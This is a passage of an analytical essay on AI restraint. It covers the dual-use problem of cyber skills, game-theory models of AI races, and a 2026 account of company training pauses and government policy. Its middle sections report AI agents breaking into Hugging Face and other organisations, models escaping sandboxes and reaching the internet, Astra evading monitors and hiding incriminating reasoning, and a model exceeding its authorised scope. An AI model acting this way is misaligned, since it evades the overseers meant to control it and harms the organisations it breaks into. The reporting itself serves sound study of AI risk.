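AI companies can withhold weapons-related biology more easily than cyber skills because fewer people need it. A doctor or vaccine researcher can get a lot of help from a model without asking how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, but anyone who maintains software may need to know exactly how an attacker would break it. Biologists working on defences against dangerous pathogens will also have some requests refused, but they are few enough for a company to consider individually.

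Developers can even keep some of the dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material about dangerous biology from the training text of fairly small models. The removal had little effect on the models' performance on unrelated tests. The models also remained ignorant through considerable further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, which matters for models that anyone can download and modify. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, and a much more capable system might work out some of what its developers had removed.

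The same method would be far less useful for cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers about pathogens and still have a model that writes good software, but leaving out everything that helps it recognise a faulty program would probably make it bad at programming.

### Are the useful skills the dangerous ones?

That difficulty leads to a broader argument that separation will get harder as AI improves. People pay for systems that can understand complicated software, plan long projects and solve scientific problems, and an attacker needs the same abilities. On this view, a company trying to automate medical research or find bugs for its customers will produce the dangerous skills without setting out to build a weapon. Improved methods will then make those skills cheaper to reproduce, and other developers will eventually offer them without restrictions. People who make this argument sometimes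 compare AI with cryptography, which governments once controlled for military reasons but could not keep to themselves after ordinary computers became fast enough to run it.

The work on GPT-6 Cyber supports the first part of this argument. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats two accounts of one project on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported that it had prepared patches covering 948 potential issues. The accounts may describe different stages, but both are plausible because a model that is good at writing exploits can usually write patches too, and vice versa.

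Cryptography is a less worrying precedent, though. It spread despite the controls, but it was mainly a means of defence. It now protects banks and private messages, so few people would want the old controls back. The comparison shows that controls on software can fail, but not that the result will be harmful.

A more practical reply is that a company unable to remove a dangerous skill can still restrict who uses it, how much, and with how much human supervision. OpenAI relied on restricting access for Astra's cyber features. A company could also limit the scale of use. The Linux project reportedly cost $1.2 million, and a company would notice if an unknown customer tried to spend that much on finding flaws. However, most attackers need far fewer than 948 vulnerabilities, and the price of a given amount of work will probably fall.

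OpenAI's definition of Critical depends largely on what a model can do without a person guiding it. Requiring a person to approve each important step would limit that autonomy, but it would not stop a criminal, who would approve the attack. Human approval is more useful when the customer is honest and the model does something nobody asked for. OpenAI monitors Astra for such behavior, and its system can pause a task until the user has reviewed it.

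OpenAI gave Astra very difficult tasks in a simulation and left the surrounding security systems exposed. Astra never tried to break into them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A system can therefore become harder to supervise even as its behavior improves. Supervision would be less reliable if a later model had a motive of its own to avoid it.

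A company can restrict its customers' access only after it has trained a model, and by then its own staff are already running the unrestricted version. Such restrictions are acceptable protection against criminals, provided nobody steals the model, but they don't protect against a loss of control during development. OpenAI accepts that unauthorised actions are a risk during internal development as well as after release, and it paused some training in the summer partly for this reason. The pause is closer to Berg's moratorium than anything OpenAI did with Astra's cyber features.

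Even against misuse, these limits work only while the strongest models remain on servers that their developers control. Some security researchers complain that the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. They have a point if those models are nearly as good as Astra. If the free models are a year behind, defenders with early access have about a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can find them with similar tools. OpenAI gives a version of this reasoning in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and it has committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support for people who protect essential services. A hospital gains very little from the delay if it hasn't installed the patches by the end of that year.

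## How competition decides whether restraint holds

A government that would lose little by giving up a dangerous technology may still refuse to, because it fears a rival will go ahead. How much this fear matters depends on what the technology offers and how dangerous people believe it is. A simple model with two rivals shows how these factors interact.

### A model of two rivals

Suppose each of two rivals must decide whether to develop a technology or hold back. Developing it brings a benefit *b*, such as new medicines or faster growth. If only one side develops it, that side also takes an edge *a* from the other, so one gains *a* and the other loses *a*. Each side that develops it also imposes an expected harm *c* on both, since neither an epidemic nor an uncontrolled AI system would stop at a border. (Expected harm is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability.) One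 side's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −*a* − *c* |
| Develop | *a* + *b* − *c* | *b* − 2*c* |

If the rival holds back, a side gains *a* + *b* − *c* by developing instead of holding back. If the rival develops, the gain is (*b* − 2*c*) − (−*a* − *c*), which is also *a* + *b* − *c*. Developing is therefore better whatever the rival does when *a* + *b* > *c*. But if both develop, each ends up with *b* − 2*c*, so both would prefer mutual restraint when *b* < 2*c*. When both conditions hold, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

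The numbers below are inventions, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | *b* | *a* | *c* | Developing alone | Both developing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon judged poor | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Weapon judged potent | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| AI judged mildly risky | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| AI judged very risky | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −4 |

If a state thinks the weapon is poor, it is worse off developing it even if its rival holds back, so restraint needs no treaty. The United States was in roughly this position when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. If both states think the same weapon is potent, each is tempted to cheat, even though the weapon is no more useful to civilians than in the first case.

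The two AI cases have the same benefit and the same competitive edge, but differ in how high the risk seems. When it seems mild, both sides prefer to develop AI, and a treaty would leave them worse off even if everyone obeyed it. When it seems high, a treaty would help both sides, though each would still gain by cheating.

Whether restraint is possible therefore depends on expected harm as well as usefulness. With *b* at 6 and *a* at 4, both states want to go ahead if they put the expected harm below 3. Between 3 and 10 they need a treaty to stop, and above 10 each would stop without one, as it would with a poor weapon. Usefulness determines how much harm a government must expect before it will stop.

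### Catching a cheat

Suppose the rivals sign a treaty. A cheat is caught with probability *p* and then suffers a penalty *s*. Cheating on a rival that holds back is no longer worthwhile when *ps* > *a* + *b* − *c*. If the penalty is 10, *p* must be above 0.1 for the potent weapon and above 0.5 for very risky AI. A treaty that deters cheating on the potent weapon could therefore be much too weak for AI, even if both sides want it to work.

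The penalty may also be hard to maintain. A state that secretly built a far more capable AI system might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone noticed. If the penalty fell from 10 to 5, even certain detection would only just offset the gain from cheating on very risky AI.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a more elaborate model to show that speed matters too. They start from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer a pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men seem to think they are in something like the very risky case.

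In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop, and neither can restart. The chance of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. Each firm wants to continue while the next step would raise its profits at a higher rate than the risk of losing everything. If both can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out slowly enough, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster eventually becomes certain.

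Trust also affects the result. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. More transparency therefore doesn't always help, although making detection very fast does.

### Racing to the precipice

In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), nobody can leave the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is then the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which also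 runs from 0 to 1, if a rival succeeds.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity, and *μ* is the top of the range of possible capabilities. If this value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

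Armstrong and his colleagues also found that if two teams at maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result, which involves a different kind of information: learning that a rival has stopped can end a race. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state was complying without revealing how much progress it had made.

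Enmity has much the same effect in this model as the edge *a* has in the simple one. But at maximum enmity, a team values a disaster and a rival's victory equally, at 0, so it has no reason to let a rival win, however terrible the disaster would be. This assumption makes the race look harder to stop than it would be if people feared extinction more than defeat.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where catastrophe can be many times as bad as winning is good. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas imply that both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about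 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each does what it expects the other to do.

The wide middle range is the paper's most useful result, because it suggests that rivals may need reassurance more than punishment. But the paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its formulas also assume that if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, so they describe a temporary pause, which is more attractive than a ban that gives up the benefits for good.

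### Would a second developer make things worse?

The simple model has no middle range because it assumes that two developers cause twice the expected harm of one. That assumption is reasonable if their risks are independent and small. Two projects that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster together have a 19% chance of causing at least one. But if both would fail for the same reason, and one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to ruin everyone, the second project adds hardly any danger.

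A state whose rival is already developing would then suffer *c* whether or not it held back. Holding back would also mean losing the benefit and the edge, so it would develop no matter how large *c* was. But if its rival held back, it would hold back too, as long as *c* was greater than *a* + *b*. Two very frightened governments could therefore end up either racing or stopping, depending on what each expected the other to do.

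*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumptions behind racing. They accept that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but think they may overestimate what the winner would gain. They also think that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The simple model leaves out this effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If holding back made the rival more likely to hold back too, a government would have a better reason for restraint than the table suggests.

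### What companies are spending

Investment gives some idea of how much companies expect to gain from AI. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend considerably more in 2027.

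Investors were less enthusiastic. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Microsoft reduced its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

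These sums do not measure *b* for the systems a treaty would forbid, because the same data centres can run today's models. Some of the spending probably reflects *a* instead, since a company may invest mainly to avoid falling behind. But the spending does make stopping more expensive. Portfolio reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in a quarter and spent $17.5 billion on computing. A company in that position could not easily afford a long pause while its rivals kept selling better models. Investors might slow the spending themselves, but their complaints were about poor returns, not danger.

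### What Washington and Beijing say

Donald Trump's statements imply that he thinks AI gives a large competitive advantage and does little harm. In September 2026 he rejected working with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" (*US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He opposed anything that would control or stifle it.

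Trump has also said that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If so, the expected harm depends on who wins, and a treaty that slowed the United States could increase the danger. But this assumes that whoever leads would use the lead to be careful, which is doubtful if they think the fears are a hoax.

Xi Jinping has emphasised both benefit and danger. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him telling the same summit that the digital economy and AI are "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that he told Trump their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His remarks to Trump sound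 closer to the very risky case, but they are weak evidence of what he believes. A government that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in asking the leading country to be careful, and the leading country has an interest in playing down the danger.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition. That may be why they could agree, since neither side loses much advantage by keeping a person in charge of starting a war. That same week the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but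 calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### How far behind are the followers?

Trump says the United States leads by a lot, and Bessent thinks China's effort to build its own chips is "probably many years behind". Neither claim is a measurement, and both men have reasons to make the lead sound large. A gap in chips also doesn't imply an equal gap in models, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice the new American rules restrict. Bessent describes Chinese models as dangerous and says attackers are using them, so he presumably doesn't think they are too far behind to do harm.

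A large lead should let the leader be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. If Trump is right about the American lead, the United States could slow down more safely than he suggests, and his argument would be stronger if China were close behind.

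But a large lead doesn't make a joint agreement easy. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With the earlier settings, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that the leader pauses, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. The leader would have to watch the follower closely or offer it a share of the benefits, so that the follower would lose less by coming second.

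### More players, different beliefs and other people's losses

A race that every developer prefers to restraint can leave them all worse off once more developers join. Suppose ten developers could each build the mildly risky AI, and each that did so imposed a harm of 2 on all ten. If they all went ahead, each would gain 6 and suffer 20. Yet each would do better by developing, whatever the others did, so a treaty would have to bind all ten.

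Governments also disagree about *c*, and nobody can measure it. If one puts it at 5 and the other at 2, the first wants a treaty and the second would rather race. Suppose the second signs anyway, perhaps in return for a trade concession. By its own estimate it would gain 8 by cheating, so with a penalty of 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 0.8, not 0.5, to deter it. Inspections therefore have to be good enough to deter the least worried party. Evidence that persuaded that party of the danger could help a treaty as much as better inspections.

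The model also assumes that whoever develops the technology bears the full harm, but a company may not. Suppose the expected harm to a country is 12, enough for its government to stop without a treaty, but a company would bear only a fifth of it. Its share is 2.4, much like the mildly risky case, so the company wants to go ahead even if its rival does too. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis similarly count only their own lost profits. Extinction would kill a company's owners too, so the mismatch is greatest in disasters they would survive, such as an AI system disabling hospitals. Courts can make a company pay for some of the damage from such a disaster, but not for more than the company is worth.

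## How AI developers and governments have held back so far

Competition gives AI companies good reasons never to stop work voluntarily. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each stopped some of their work more than once, though no law required it. The longest training halt either has announced is a delay of at least six weeks. No government is known to have forbidden a training run.

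### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires more safeguards as its models become more capable, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy once committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

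Anthropic's old rule for when to stop depended only on its own safeguards, but the new one also depends on how close its rivals are. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, cites Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause.

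Anthropic could argue that a company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first, and that outsiders who had relied on it then know they need something stronger, such as a law. Within months Anthropic also stopped some of its work though no pledge required it to, so its written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour.

### The pauses of August and September

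In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

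Anthropic paused more narrowly the same summer. After its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, it paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. Each company was mainly responding to its own incidents.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped much of its internal use of them. It then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and restarted training on 1 October, ending the 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause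 over security concerns*.

OpenAI did a lot of useful work in 11 days, so even a short pause can do some good. But OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

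OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A rival that had paused in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have spent those weeks waiting while OpenAI was already training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each firm quickly seeing what the other does, so a delay like this could undermine it.

No rival seems to have joined OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. It may not have known about the pause, which OpenAI disclosed later that week, but it did not announce one of its own afterwards.

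### A finished model that OpenAI kept back

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June that year, and that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the remark. This four-month delay is by far the longest that either company has claimed.

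Withholding a finished model is expensive, because the company has already paid to train it and loses the sales. But it does not necessarily slow research, since the company's staff can keep using the model to build the next one. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made a similar distinction in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could choose not to deploy what they had developed.

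Delaying a release, like OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber features, does more to protect against criminals than against a loss of control during development. After shelving one model, OpenAI still announced another, GPT-6 Cyber, in November.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January, Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable, but between OpenAI's two pauses he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

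He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps need the agreement of others.

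He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the models safer. He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

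Amodei wants companies to slow down once their systems are capable enough for researchers to learn from them. That timing makes sense for research, since it is hard to fix a fault that no model yet has. But by then companies will have acquired customers, investors and rivals, all of which make slowing down harder. The mirror-life scientists instead asked people to stop while almost nobody would lose by agreeing. They could ask this early because they did not need to study the organism to decide against creating it.

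Employees of AI companies signed an open letter with a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's essay links to it. The biologists' 1974 letter had more direct force because its signatories could postpone their own experiments. Most AI company employees cannot cancel a training run, although they can refuse to work on one or resign.

### Who followed Amodei

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman wrote three days after the essay that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing is not stopping. Musk replied "Dario is right", which did not commit him to any policy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Outlook India's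 *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Admitting outside evaluators is the clearest case of one company following another. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept it. He says they let evaluators in but don't give them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even so, two close competitors have begun opening their laboratories to outsiders, which would have been a considerable surprise a year earlier.

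Companies can copy a promise of openness more easily than a halt to training, because a company can let evaluators in and still keep up with its rivals. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The site is a weak source, but if its count is right, Hassabis's support for pacing did not noticeably delay his company's products.

The companies also face a legal risk that biologists did not have in 1974. Rivals who agree to slow down may break the law, presumably because competition law restricts agreements to limit production. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Without that support, companies can only pause separately. When OpenAI stopped in September, its competitors kept working, so the frontier may have advanced almost as fast as before.

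### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November until January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had prompted it, and that Amodei said he would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had also pushed back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

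The company seems to have used the time to improve safety and security. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research on new models continues, and Amodei accepts that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

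Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule directly limits recursive self-improvement inside the company, which delaying a public release has little effect on.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has offered. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought slowing to 85 kilometres an hour would have been a fairer comparison.

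Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. On that assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add 84 days in total, a 60-day wait about a year, and a 90-day wait about 18 months. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so even if all that help disappeared for 14 days, the company would lose only about a week of progress.

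### How much did the stops cost?

OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay. If the typical lead of "a few months" between American companies means three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause is about an eighth of that lead and Anthropic's six-week delay is almost half. By that measure, Anthropic's delay is a serious sacrifice and OpenAI's is a minor one. But a company may recover part of the time if it trains its next model on better-secured computers and has fewer faults to repair later.

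The blog Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic sacrificed much by delaying for six weeks. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, which the blogger takes as a sign that investors did not think the delay would hurt the company.

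The share price is weaker evidence than it looks. An index provider was adding Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares. Tech Trenches itself also reports that on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors had therefore known about most of the delay for five weeks, and whatever they thought it would cost should already have been in the price. The prospectus also makes the delay more believable, since lying in one is illegal, and the blogger accepts that something was probably delayed.

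The complaint about timing is stronger, because Anthropic kept selling new models throughout the autumn and postponed work that would have earned money only later. A company about to raise $81.3 billion also benefits from looking responsible. The delay may still have been sincere, but we can infer little from Anthropic's willingness to wait six weeks in November about whether it would wait a year if its investors objected.

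Sceptics also say that companies stop only after something has gone wrong, which is true of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's stop in the summer. It is less true of the November delay, although Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack when he first called for a slower pace. Stopping after an incident is sensible. But OpenAI had time to make repairs after its agents' escapes because the damage was small, and people who fear losing control of superintelligence do not expect such a warning every time.

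Companies gave up training time, and in two cases delayed finished models, while their rivals carried on. This is good evidence that a company can make at least a short unilateral stop despite competition. These cases provide little evidence that a company would accept a long stop, because none has tried one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei said in January that he would prefer a pause if an agreement were enforceable, which suggests that he would, but his reasons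 about benefits and safety would still apply. If he would refuse even a pause that bound everyone, an enforceable treaty would not change his mind unless he also became more worried about safety or less hopeful about the benefits.

### Washington and its accord

Amodei wants limits on how fast companies develop AI, which would need the American government's help, but Donald Trump refused in September to slow AI down. His government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

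The Accord brought in companies that had made few commitments of their own, and Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But none of the six signatories gave up a model or a day of training, and getting them to do so would be much harder than getting them to accept an auditor.

In its November statement, OpenAI goes further by calling for shared standards, so that a cautious developer does not fall behind a careless one, and proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so its proposals stop short of the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants. A company that has suffered from pausing has an obvious interest in making its rivals bear the burden of the next pause, but it can also be right that they should do so.

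Some people think the companies would gain too much from such rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls Amodei's plan very dangerous. He objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave without discussing how to keep regulators in check, and that leading companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep others out. His worry about regulators is reasonable. But a waiting period for frontier models would delay the leading companies and give those behind a chance to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep newcomers out.

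Members of Congress disagree about how strictly to limit AI, and at least one wants much stricter limits than either company does. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence before 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

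### Talks with China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

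These are worthwhile aims, but none of them limits what either country may build. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. No written statement after the talks included the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions. Because that understanding is unwritten, it gives commanders no clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without such limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

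China publicly welcomed the talks. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows it emphasizing progress in AI, with no suggestion of slowing down. But Alberto quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal in Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but Amodei's proposal made the accusation easy to make. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips and preventing it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan out of much the same suspicion.

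### Laws that companies have to obey

The European Union has gone further than the American federal government. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. OpenAI ended its September pause when it was satisfied with its own progress, but a company cannot end its duties under the Act that way. It is too early to know how far the Commission will use its powers against a leading American company.

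American states have acted too. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one, so a company can comply without changing what it does. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, which could expose this kind of gap if the auditors are independent and competent. Even a good audit shows the public only whether a company follows its rules, which may still allow it to build something very dangerous.

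Amodei's proposals for a federal law would go further. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. He says that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it, as it dropped its pledge in February.

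### Nixon's decision and the BWC

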